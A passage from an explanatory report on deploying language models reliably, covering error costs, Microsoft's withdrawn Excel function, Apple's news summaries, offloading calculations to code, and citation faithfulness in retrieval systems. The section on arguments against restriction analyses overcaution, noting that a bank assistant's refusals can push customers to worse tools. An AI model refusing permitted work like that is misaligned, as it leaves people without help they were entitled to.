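The average loss can be acceptable even when a rare error would be disastrous. Suppose that nearly all escaped errors cost $10, but one in 100,000 costs $5 million. The average loss is about $60, which is below the $85 limit, so the model passes. A test of 3,000 cases would almost certainly not include a $5 million error, and a small company might not survive one. Medical errors can follow a similar pattern, with most minor and a few serious, as in GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits.

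The inequality also subtracts one person's loss from another person's gain. The two Munich publishers gained nothing from Google's summaries and hadn't agreed to take part. A team that counts only what it might have to pay will set L too low whenever the victim is unlikely to sue.

It is better to count the harm to everyone and to rule out some tasks whatever the total. It is reasonable to rule out any task where a single error could cause death, financial ruin or a false accusation of a crime, unless a qualified person checks every output. Which tasks to rule out is a moral judgment, so more precise values of e and L won't settle it.

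### Microsoft's COPILOT function in Excel

Microsoft's handling of Excel is an unusually clear example of a company restricting a language model. In August 2025, Microsoft released a preview of a function that let people call a model from a spreadsheet cell. One of its examples, reported in ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel*, was `=COPILOT("Summarize this feedback", A2:A20)`, which summarizes the comments in 19 cells.

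On its support page, Microsoft recommended the function for summarizing, classifying and writing text, where exact accuracy wasn't necessary. It told users to choose native formulas such as SUM and AVERAGE for calculations, and XLOOKUP for looking up data in the workbook. It also advised against using the output for financial reporting, legal documents or other high-stakes work, and warned that the function might return a different result each time Excel recalculated.

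The advice about calculations was sound. Recommending summaries is also reasonable for some uses, even though they often contain errors. A manager who wants a rough idea of 19 comments loses little if the summary is slightly wrong, and can check the comments in column A. The same summary in a report to a regulator could do serious damage, and Microsoft advised against that kind of use.

Microsoft put these limits in its documentation, where many users would never see them. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* shows someone using the function to calculate George Washington's age at death. Every call came with the same warning that the content might be incorrect, so the warning didn't help people decide which cells to check.

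Microsoft then withdrew the function before its general release, which had been planned for January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year*. Microsoft's notice of 13 August, *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), set the withdrawal for 14 September and directed users to the Copilot side pane, a chat window next to the spreadsheet. The notice presents the change as a way to "streamline" Copilot in Excel and gives no technical reason. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* also found the explanation lacking in detail.

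Office Watch suggests that Microsoft may have worried about the cost of running the model, lawsuits over wrong information, or security, but calls these guesses. So the withdrawal isn't evidence that the function made too many errors.

It changed how errors could get into a spreadsheet. A formula puts its result straight into a cell, where other formulas may use it. With the side pane, someone has to read the answer and paste it in. Office Watch objects to the extra work, but it gives that person a chance to notice a mistake. They may still overlook it, since the NYU Langone pilot suggested that people can miss errors when they edit AI drafts.

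### Apple's summaries of news alerts

Apple's restriction followed public errors by a feature, released in October 2024, that used a language model to shorten notifications on its phones. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone. In December the feature turned a BBC alert into the false statement that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. It also shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested".

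The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes what followed. The BBC complained in December, and in January Apple promised an update to make it clearer when AI had written a summary. Critics said this wasn't enough. Later that month Apple switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, but kept them in italics for other apps.

For news alerts, the decision is easy to defend. A headline is already a summary, so shortening it saves the reader a few seconds at most, and the phone can always show the original. The false summaries harmed people and organizations that hadn't chosen the feature, including Mangione and the BBC, whose logo appeared beside a statement it never made. Willison argued that language models shouldn't summarize headlines without human review. Such review is hard to arrange when the phone generates each summary just before its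 owner reads it.

Apple restored the summaries in July 2025 in a test version of its next operating system, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Users could switch them on or off for each category of app. News summaries now appeared in italics with the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and users could report a problem. News and entertainment was the only category with a warning, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26* quotes the warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headline. Verify Information." In September Apple released the feature to everyone whose phone supported it.

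The label corrects one of the original faults, because readers can now see that the BBC didn't write the summary. It doesn't help anyone whom a summary falsely describes. Following the warning to verify the information takes longer than reading the original headline would have.

It is harder to tell whether the summaries became more accurate. Apple said it had improved them but gave few details. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that one reviewer saw about one wrong summary per week before the suspension and could recall none from the months after the feature returned. This is encouraging, but people don't usually open every article to check the alert. Even 300 correct summaries in a row would be consistent with a 1% error rate, which would produce many false headlines across hundreds of millions of phones.

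A later test, AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), found that Apple's underlying model still invented an association in 15% of its summaries of 900 ambiguous social situations. The researchers made the situations ambiguous on purpose, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary headlines.

### What zero error would cost

When Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders demanded that they stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. That standard is practical for news alerts because an app can meet it by showing the original headline, which sacrifices very little. Most other products would have to sacrifice much more to meet it.

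Kalai and colleagues say that a question database with a calculator would never hallucinate. If a company built one for customer support, with checked answers to 200 questions that cover 60% of what customers ask, it would make nothing up, but it would leave 400 of every 1,000 questions unanswered. Adding another 200 answers would help much less than the first 200 did, because the remaining questions are rarer.

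Whether those 400 customers would be better off with a language model depends on L, the average loss per escaped error. With the error rate and costs used earlier, if L is $50, each answer is worth $2 − $0.30 − 0.02 × $50 = $0.70, so declining all 400 gives up $280. If L is $200, each answer loses $2.30, so declining all 400 saves $920. A company could therefore reasonably let the model answer questions about resetting a password and use only checked answers for questions about refunds.

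The database would have errors too, because someone has to write the stored answers and update them when a policy changes. If Air Canada's chatbot was of this older kind, its false statement about fares was a stored answer that somebody at the company had approved.

### Arguments against restriction

The most obvious objection to withdrawing a whole feature because of its worst uses is that people also lose its best ones. When Microsoft announced the end of the COPILOT function, the Excel trainer Chris Menard compared it with another Copilot feature for rating the sentiment of comments, extracting ZIP codes and cleaning up addresses. In Chris Menard Training's *Excel COPILOT Function Is Going Away*, Menard calls the function very good at reading text, but admits to being in a minority in loving it. An ordinary formula can extract a ZIP code from a tidy address, but it can't judge sentiment.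 It is usually better to restrict how a feature is used than to withdraw it.

People may also take the task to a worse tool. Office Watch directed readers who were losing the COPILOT function to another company's add-in, which puts a language model in spreadsheet cells in much the same way. In finance, 49% of respondents to an EY survey that Randall cites had used AI in the previous six months to help with saving or investing. If a bank's assistant refuses to discuss pensions, some customers will instead ask a free chatbot, which won't have the bank's documents or checks.

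Suppose a bank's assistant would give a wrong answer in 2% of uses. If it declines instead, and 40% of the customers it turns away ask a general chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, then 8% of all the customers turned away get a wrong answer, four times the original rate. The bank probably wouldn't be liable for those answers, which gives it a reason to prefer refusing even when its customers end up worse off. This objection to refusing is strongest when the assistant offers nothing else. Customers have less reason to look elsewhere if the assistant opens the relevant page or connects them to an adviser when it refuses.

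A rule can also remain sensible after the weakness that helped justify it has faded. Recent models, for example, multiply three-digit numbers far more reliably than GPT-4 did, but a rule against letting a model multiply still makes sense because code gives exact answers and costs almost nothing to run.

A rule against summarizing contracts is different, because no formula can summarize a contract. The rule is justified only while too many errors go undetected, and a better model or a better check could make it obsolete. If the team hasn't recorded why it made the rule, nobody will know when to reconsider it.

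### When to test again

A team should therefore record the reason for each limit, the model version, the date, the test results and the result that would justify lifting the limit. The inequality gives that last figure. If an escaped error costs $200 on average and the other figures stay the same, the escape rate must be below $1.70 ÷ $200 = 0.85%. If checks catch 60% of errors, the model must be wrong less than about 2.1% of the time. By the rule of three, roughly 140 independent cases without an error would be enough to show this. The team will need more cases if the model makes even a few mistakes.

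It makes sense to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the product's code stays the same. Microsoft warned that the model behind the COPILOT function would change over time and that the same formula might then give different results. Other good reasons to repeat the test are a change to the instructions or tools, a new type of document or user, and a reported error. Regular repeats, perhaps every six months, cover changes that nobody noticed. The team should keep some test cases that it has never used to adjust the product, since otherwise the test may only measure how well the team has fixed old mistakes.

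The same tests may show that a limit should be tighter. Newer models don't reliably guess less or summarize more faithfully, so a team's approval of one model shouldn't automatically extend to the next.

When the results justify lifting a limit, the team can start with a small group of users or the kind of request where errors do the least harm, and keep a way to switch the feature off. Apple did part of this when it restored news summaries in a test version first, let people turn them off and gave them a way to report errors. Publishing how often the new summaries were wrong would have made the return more convincing. A small trial may miss rare errors. With an escape rate of 0.5%, a trial of 500 uses would produce two or three escaped errors on average, but it has about an 8% chance of producing none.

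## Giving calculations to code

A team that gives a calculation to code still has to connect the code to the conversation. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant, "What would I pay a month on 200 grand at 6% over 30 years?" The question contains everything the standard loan formula needs, but customers phrase such questions in too many ways for ordinary code to read them easily. A language model can read them, so it usually extracts the quantities (a loan of $200,000, a yearly rate of 6% and a term of 30 years). Code then computes the monthly payment of $1,199.10 and inserts it into the reply.

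Having code do the calculations removes the wrong carries and misaligned digits that make a language model's unaided sums unreliable. Most of the remaining errors come from the steps before and after the calculation, which the model still does.

### Programs instead of written reasoning

Two research teams published the idea in November 2022. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few example word problems, each solved with a short Python program. Codex then wrote a similar program for each new problem, and Python ran it to get the answer.

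Codex solved 72.0% of a set of school-level word problems by writing Python programs and 65.6% by writing out its reasoning. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, Codex solved 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with written reasoning. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same for small and large numbers, which suggests that the plan was sound and the arithmetic failed. The programs also did worse with large numbers. Python adds large numbers as exactly as small ones, so the unfamiliar numbers probably led Codex to write some worse programs.

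In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested much the same method on questions about companies' financial reports, where the numbers are often in the millions. On one set of these questions, using programs raised Codex's accuracy from 40.4% to 64.5% and GPT-4's from 58.2% to 74.0%.

They also compared it with a simpler remedy, letting the model reason in words and correcting its sums with a calculator afterward. On the school-level problems, this raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.4%, while programs reached 71.6%. The correction step followed rigid rules and missed many of the sums. When the programs used the letters a, b and c instead of descriptive names such as `total_eggs`, their accuracy fell from 71.6% to 60.2%.

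### A worked example

GitHub Next's "GPT-4 with Calc" applied the method to the question of how many years something growing at 30% a year takes to double. A typical answer from GPT-4 alone was about 2.53 years, which is plausible but wrong, because the quantity would have grown by only 94% in that time.

GitHub Next therefore told the model not to answer the question, and to write a calculation that would help answer it. GPT-4 wrote this code (shown here without its comments):

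```python
growth_rate = 0.3
initial_amount = 1
doubling_amount = 2
doubling_time = np.log(doubling_amount / initial_amount) / np.log(1 + growth_rate)
```

The quantity grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, so it has doubled after t years if 1.3ᵗ = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

t = ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 0.6931 / 0.2624 = 2.64

Python returned a number beginning with 2.6419. The program sent the question, the code and this result back to GPT-4, which wrote that the answer was approximately 2.64 years.

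People can also check the code. If GPT-4 had misread 30% as 3%, Python would have returned 23.4 years without warning, but the line `growth_rate = 0.03` would have shown the mistake.

GitHub Next's other tests suggest that the method helps most when the calculation is the hard part. Errors fell from 36% to zero on 11 unit conversions and from 50% to zero on eight questions about tables. GPT-4 got ten of 14 financial calculations wrong without the method and two wrong with it. The improvement was smaller on 2,303 word puzzles, which usually take more interpretation before there is anything to calculate. Wrong answers there fell from 253 to 145.

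### Three ways to combine a model with code

In GitHub Next's method, the model writes a new program for each request. Alternatively, developers can write and test fixed functions in advance, so that the model only chooses a function and fills in its inputs. The application can also compute the figure before it calls the model, which then only explains the result.

| Design | What the model chooses | Best suited to |
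|---|---|---|
| Free-form code | the formula and the inputs | one-off questions from people who can check the code |
| Fixed function | which function to use, and the inputs | common calculations that users describe in their own words |
| Figure computed beforehand | only the words of the explanation | bills, balances, usage totals and other figures the product already holds |

Free-form code is the most flexible design. An analyst exploring a sales file may ask dozens of questions that no developer predicted. The analyst can read the code if an answer looks odd, but a customer asking about a loan usually can't. The code also has to run in a restricted environment because it could do damage. Chen and colleagues give the example of code that deletes a folder, and they blocked the model from loading any extra Python modules.

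A fixed function suits the loan question. The developer writes something like `monthly_payment(loan_usd, yearly_rate_percent, years)`, tests it against known answers, and declares a type for each input, such as a number, a date or an item from a list. The program can then reject a call that leaves out the number of years or gives a word where a number belongs. But someone has to write a function for every calculation, and the assistant needs a sensible reply when no function fits.

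Computing the figure beforehand is the safest design when it is possible. Suppose a business customer asks an internet provider's assistant how much data the company used in November. The customer has logged in and picked the month from a menu, so the program can run a query that a developer has already tested:

```sql
SELECT SUM(gigabytes)
FROM data_usage
WHERE account_id = 4172
  AND used_at >= '2026-11-01'
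  AND used_at <  '2026-12-01';
```

The query returns 1,284.6 GB, and the same query for October returns 1,120.3 GB. Code calculates the increase as 14.7%, and another query shows that online backups account for 150 of the extra 164 GB. The model receives these results and writes only the second sentence of the customer's message, which explains the increase: "Your company used 1,284.6 GB in November, 14.7% more than in October. Most of the increase came from online backups."

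The tested query also defines exactly when November starts and ends. A model writing its own query might ask for records between 1 and 30 November. If the records include the time of day, many databases will treat "30 November" as midnight at the start of that day. The total would omit nearly all of the last day's usage, about 3% of the month's, and few customers would notice. A developer who tests the fixed query can find this mistake and correct it for every customer.

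### Evidence from clinical calculators

Doctors use many standard formulas, for example to estimate kidney function or the severity of liver disease, which makes medicine useful for comparing free-form code with fixed functions. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Goodell and colleagues had language models use clinical calculators. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports that calculators built for each task reduced wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for assistants based on GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for those based on Llama models. The calculators also did better than letting the model write and run its own code or look up reference material.

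Running code makes the arithmetic exact, but the model still has to supply the right formula. Results on *MedCalc-Bench*, a 2024 test, suggest that this was a large part of the problem. The test gives a model a patient description and asks for the result of one of 55 clinical calculators. When Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, added the calculator's formula and scoring rules to the prompt, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 cases. The model could run Python in both conditions, though it was not instructed to. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 61.3% in an earlier company test with Python and long reasoning, but the version of the questions used may not be comparable.

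Some of the remaining errors came from faults in the test. Krohn-Grimberghe gave a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong even with the formula and some extra guidance, and it solved 140 of them. Of the other 58, the audit attributed 19 to faults in the test's answers or scoring and 29 to the model, and found 10 too ambiguous to judge.

Fixed functions can also contain errors. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 in the test's calculators, which were ordinary deterministic code. One calculator converted fentanyl patches to an equivalent dose of morphine with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4, making the result about 18 times too small. In another, a programmer had misspelled "disease", so every patient with liver disease scored zero points for it.

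Code repeats a mistake like this for every patient it applies to, which could do more harm than a model's occasional error. But the mistake is also easier to find and fix in code. A developer can run each function on published examples with known answers, test values just above and below every threshold, and have a specialist check the formula against its original source.

A language model can help write the functions. *AgentMD* describes a system that wrote more than 2,000 clinical calculators from the abstracts of medical papers and stored them as reusable programs. In a manual evaluation, 100 of these calculators passed 91.6% of the tests. They are good first drafts, but at that pass rate a hospital would need to check each calculator before adding it to the approved list.

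### When the model doesn't call the tool

A tested function can't prevent arithmetic errors if the model answers without calling it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did in the addition tests by Bie and colleagues.

Smaller models skip the tool much more often. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 4,000 arithmetic problems. Each model first tried every problem ten times without a calculator. The paper counted the calculator as necessary for that model if any of the ten answers was wrong, then recorded whether the model used it when offered. The models skipped the calculator when it was necessary, or used it when it wasn't, on 26.5% to 54.0% of the problems, depending on the model.

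In a product, a needless calculator call usually just adds a short delay, while a skipped one can show a customer a wrong figure. Qwen3-8B made mostly needless calls, but it also skipped the calculator on about 24% of the problems that needed it. The other three models skipped it on 70% to 75% of such problems. Large commercial models probably do better, but a team that chooses a small model to save money or run on a phone can expect errors like these.

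Telling a model when to use the calculator doesn't work reliably. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Instructions that discouraged tool use reduced the number of calls, but also did so on hard tasks that needed a tool. Cheng and colleagues found one reason instructions may not be enough. The models' internal states often indicated whether a problem needed the calculator, and most wrong choices came from a failure to act on that information.

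Enforcing the call in code is safer. The major developers' interfaces let a program require the model to call a tool, or a particular tool, before it replies. The program can also check its log. If a reply to a loan question gives a payment amount but the loan function never ran, the program can withhold the reply and try again.

Requiring a tool call for every message would create new errors, because many messages need no calculation. Even without such a requirement, leading models called a tool about 20% of the time when all the tools on offer were irrelevant to the request, according to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026). A product can limit the problem by offering only the functions that suit the current page, and by requiring a call only after the user has opened the loan calculator or a separate step has identified the message as a loan question.

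Requiring a model to call a tool doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In the multiplication tests of *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a calculator corrected nearly every wrong answer for four of six models and almost never made a right one wrong. But a Llama 3.2 model gained nothing from the calculator and got 166 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. A team should therefore test the model with the tool switched on, even if the tool makes no errors.

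### When the model chooses the wrong formula

Code can calculate accurately and still give a wrong answer if the formula is wrong. In one problem from the paper by Gao and colleagues, a bakery starts with 200 loaves, sells 132 and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. A model reasoning in words subtracted the 6 instead of adding them, and answered 62 instead of 74. A calculator would have given the same wrong answer, because 200 − 132 − 6 is 62.

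The doubling question has a similar problem, because it doesn't specify what kind of rate the 30% is. The formula ln 2 / ln 1.3 is right if 30% is the total growth over a year, which most people would assume. If it is a continuous rate, as in some scientific and financial models, the right formula is ln 2 / 0.3, which gives 2.31 years.

A fixed function prevents the model from inventing a formula, but the model can still choose the wrong function. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave nine models multiple-choice questions about which medical calculator to use. On 100 of the questions, two people averaged 79.5% correct, while the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 66.0%. The sample is small, and the gap may have closed because o1 is now an old model. Among the best models, 49.3% of errors were failures of comprehension and only 7.1%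 came from not knowing enough about the calculators, so longer descriptions of each function might not have helped much.

Offering fewer functions would probably reduce errors, because a model choosing between two loan functions has less room for error than one choosing among 200. When two formulas are easy to confuse, as with margin and markup, the assistant can ask which one the user wants, or show both results with a short definition of each.

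Function names should also include the formula's version. Doctors have used several versions of MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease, and Krohn-Grimberghe found that models sometimes recalled a different version from the one the test required. If the function is called `meld_3_0` and the reply names the version, a doctor can see which formula produced the score.

### When the model misreads an input or a unit

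Wrong inputs may be the most common error that remains. Chen and colleagues examined 198 financial questions that their method got wrong. In 47% of them the program used the wrong values, in 33% it used the wrong logic, and in 15% it did both. (The other 5% turned out to be right.)

Current models still make this kind of mistake in large spreadsheets. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 requests that professionals wrote about complete workbooks and data files. The models could run Python and had up to an hour for each attempt. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median score was 19.3%.

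These scores understate the models' ability. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion on a list, with about 11 criteria per list on average. A model that met each of 11 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would pass only 40% of its attempts. The professionals also based the requests on work that AI models had failed at before, so models should do better on everyday requests.

Garre and colleagues analyzed four failures, and in each the model had missed something in the file. One request asked for a table of rental properties whose discounts were ending or whose leases had a break that could still be used. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, listed six of the nine that qualified. The other three qualified only because of break clauses on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of the clauses. If a program had then totaled the rent for the listed properties, it would have added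 correctly but left out a third of the qualifying properties.

Wrong inputs can also spread. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested eight models on 100 financial workbooks, with an average of more than 1,100 cells to fill in or change in each. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, got about 90% of the cells right but completed only 34 workbooks without an error. The errors must cluster, because independent errors at that rate would leave almost no chance of even one perfect workbook. This is probably because one bad reference affects every cell that depends on it. In one workbook, Opus used correct textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by shares outstanding, but got only 4.1% of the cells right because it pointed the formulas at the wrong rows.

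Larger files make these mistakes more likely. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) concluded that no language model on its own was accurate enough for unsupervised work on financial spreadsheets. On a file covering 152 companies and eight funds, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both fell to 55% accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82%. All three have successors, which may do better.

A product can catch some wrong inputs. In the loan example, the function expects the yearly rate as a percentage, so the model should pass 6. If it passes 0.06, the function will treat the rate as 0.06% and return a payment of $560.58, less than half the correct figure. The type check will accept 0.06 because it is a number, but a range check that rejects rates below 0.5% or above 30% will catch the error.

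The model should pass the number and its unit in separate fields, and code should do the conversion. The code can then reject a number that has no unit. Relying on a model to find unit mistakes later would be risky. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, which tested models on repairing workbooks with planted errors, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected an average of only 45% of the affected cells when the error was a unit mismatch.

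For spreadsheets, the model can pass the location of a value instead of the value itself. If it passes "cell C14", code reads the number from the file, so the model can't mistype it. The program can also show the row and column labels, such as "Revenue, 2025", which makes a wrong row easier to spot. Showing how many items the code included in a total also helps. A property manager who knows that nine leases are up for review will notice a total that covers six.

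None of these checks would catch the error if the customer wanted a 25-year loan and the model passed 30. The assistant can show the inputs and ask the customer to confirm them: "$200,000 at 6% a year for 30 years. Is that right?" This works best with a few inputs that the customer already knows. People tend to approve long lists without reading them, so asking for confirmation at every step may help little. It makes sense to ask before a payment or a contract, and to just show the inputs beside the answer in less serious cases.

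### When the model miscopies the result

A model may call the right function with the right inputs and then type the answer incorrectly. Bie and colleagues saw this error in tests with numbers of up to 100 digits, and it is probably much rarer with a six-digit loan payment. The error is easy to prevent because the model doesn't need to type the number.

The model can write a placeholder where the figure belongs, as in "Your monthly payment would be {monthly_payment}." The program replaces the placeholder with the function's result, rounded and formatted with commas and a currency sign. If the model leaves out the placeholder or writes its own figure, the program can reject the sentence and have the model rewrite it.

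The model could still misplace a correct figure, for example by using October's total in a sentence about November. Clear placeholder names such as `{october_total_gb}` make this less likely. For the most important figures, developers can write the whole sentence themselves, as in the data usage example, and leave only the explanation to the model.

Placeholders also don't prevent errors in the words around a number, such as the one GPT-4 made when it compared Gap's and lululemon's sales growth. Code can make these comparisons too, and supply "more" or "less" along with the figure.

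## Tying summaries and answers to source text

A program can calculate a figure and put it into the assistant's reply. What a staff handbook says about unused leave can't be calculated, but a program can find the relevant passage and give it to the model. This is the most common form of grounding. It makes invented facts less likely and gives people a source to check the answer against. How well it works depends on whether the program finds the right text and how freely the model can reword it.

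### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Most assistants that answer questions from a large collection of documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose a company has 3,000 pages of policies, and an employee asks, "How many days of leave can I carry into next year?"

1. Before anyone asks a question, the program splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, and stores each one with its title and date.
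2. A program called an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they use different words.
3. When the question arrives, the program turns it into a list of numbers too, and finds the passages whose lists are closest to it. Many products also run a keyword search, which is better at finding exact names and part numbers.
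4. The program puts the best few passages into the prompt with the question. It tells the model to answer only from these passages, or to reply that they don't contain the answer.
5. The model writes the answer, usually with links to the passages.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) calls a setting "open-book" when the model answers from source text it is given, and "closed-book" when it answers from memory. Providing the source should help most with facts that appear once or never in the training text, such as one company's rules on leave.

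### Where retrieval goes wrong

The search may find a passage that resembles the question but isn't relevant to it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist. It returned a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the plaintiff's name was similar. In the leave example, the 2024 and 2026 handbooks may contain almost the same paragraph with different limits, and searching by meaning can't determine which limit applies. Ordinary code can prevent this by removing outdated documents before the search. Splitting a document into passages can also separate a rule from its exception, for example if the passage that allows five days ends just before the sentence that excludes temporary staff.

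The model may also misread the right passage. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another legal tool, generated a claim that the US Supreme Court had established a rule in *Robers v. United States*, when the court had decided the opposite. Magesh and colleagues suggest a model may follow its training instead of the retrieved text, especially if its training data covered a general rule far more than the special case in question.

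Finally, the model may add something from memory. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. If a handbook has no rule on carrying over leave, a model may supply the one most companies have.

A team can find out which step failed by recording the passages that the program retrieved for each question. If the right passage is missing, the search failed; otherwise, the problem lies in the instructions or the model. Both steps must succeed, so if the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions and the model uses it correctly 95% of the time, the assistant answers 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of questions correctly. Improving the model alone could raise this to at most 90%.

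### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Legal publishers advertised RAG as a solution to hallucination, with LexisNexis promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested three commercial tools on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance so they couldn't pick questions to suit the results.

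A response counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as supporting a claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

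Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers than Lexis+ AI, because it searched only a collection of articles by the publisher's own lawyers. The two tools seem equally reliable in the last column, but if we leave out the incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 45% for each of the other tools. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which left more room for mistakes.

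All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did from memory. The comparison may slightly overstate their advantage, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it less likely to answer "I don't know."

These rates are out of date, since LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test and language models have improved a great deal since then. The study still shows how convincing a bad citation can be. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. A lawyer who followed the link would find a real case on the right subject and would have to read it to discover the problem.

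### Why a citation is not proof

A citation shows readers where to check a statement, but the source may not support it. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, linked to a page that contradicted the chatbot's answer.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when models search the web and write reports with citations. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models on questions from two research benchmarks. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for six of the models.

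| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages learns little about whether the claims are right. The models have successors, but a newer model isn't always better at this. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5.

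The true support rates may be somewhat higher. When several sentences came before a citation, the researchers applied it to all of them, including some it may not have been meant to cover. They also used a language model to judge support, and counted a claim as unsupported when the verdict was uncertain.

More searching made the citations less reliable. Sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims when it could make only two tool calls, but 17% when the limit was 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to combine accurately. A product team should therefore try giving the model a few well-chosen passages before giving it everything that might be relevant.

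A claim can be true even when its citation doesn't support it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source research systems and measured what share of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. The share was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hallucinations made up only about 11% of the errors in MS-Agent's reports, which sometimes cited the system's own notes instead of the original pages. They made up 95% of the errors in reports from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model that often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

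In systems like AI-Q, some models read web pages and write notes, and another model turns the notes into a report. Claims and citations can change along the way. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's report writer extracts from the original pages instead of notes, the share of sentences with a supporting citation rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. That gain could be partly chance, since the test had only 50 questions. The share of accurate citations rose more clearly, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

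*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that a measured support rate depends on the judge as well as the citations, so a team comparing two products should use the same judge for both. The team should also check whether each product finds the sources that matter. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a test of a small model, sources supported at most about 58% of the cited claims. One set-up that reached this level found only about 40% of the papers it should have cited.

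### Five ways to present a source

A designer can reduce these errors by limiting how much the model writes. Suppose a town council has an assistant that answers questions about its reports, and someone asks whether Northgate library is getting busier. The relevant report has three sentences, which the program has labeled:

- **P1:** Northgate library recorded 48,200 visits in 2025.
- **P2:** In 2024 it recorded 41,600.
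- **P3:** The 2025 figure includes people who came only for a vaccination clinic in the building.

Recorded visits rose by 16%, but the report doesn't show how much of the rise came from the clinic. The table lists five ways to present this information, starting with the one that gives the model the most freedom.

| Design | A good result | An error that could still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Free summary | "Recorded visits rose 16% in 2025, but that year's figure includes visitors to a vaccination clinic." | "Northgate library became 16% more popular in 2025." |
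| Summary with a citation on each sentence | "Recorded visits rose 16% (P1, P2). The 2025 figure includes visitors to a clinic (P3)." | "Recorded visits rose 16%, mostly because of a clinic (P1, P2, P3)." |
| Fixed form | Visits in 2025: 48,200. Visits in 2024: 41,600. Limits on the figures: the text of P3. | The form shows the two years' figures the wrong way round. |
| Copied passages | P1, P2 and P3, word for word | P1 and P2 without P3 |
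| Source with no summary | The whole report | The reader overlooks P3. |

A summary that isn't tied to the source text is easy to read, and it is good enough when little depends on the details or the reader already knows the document.

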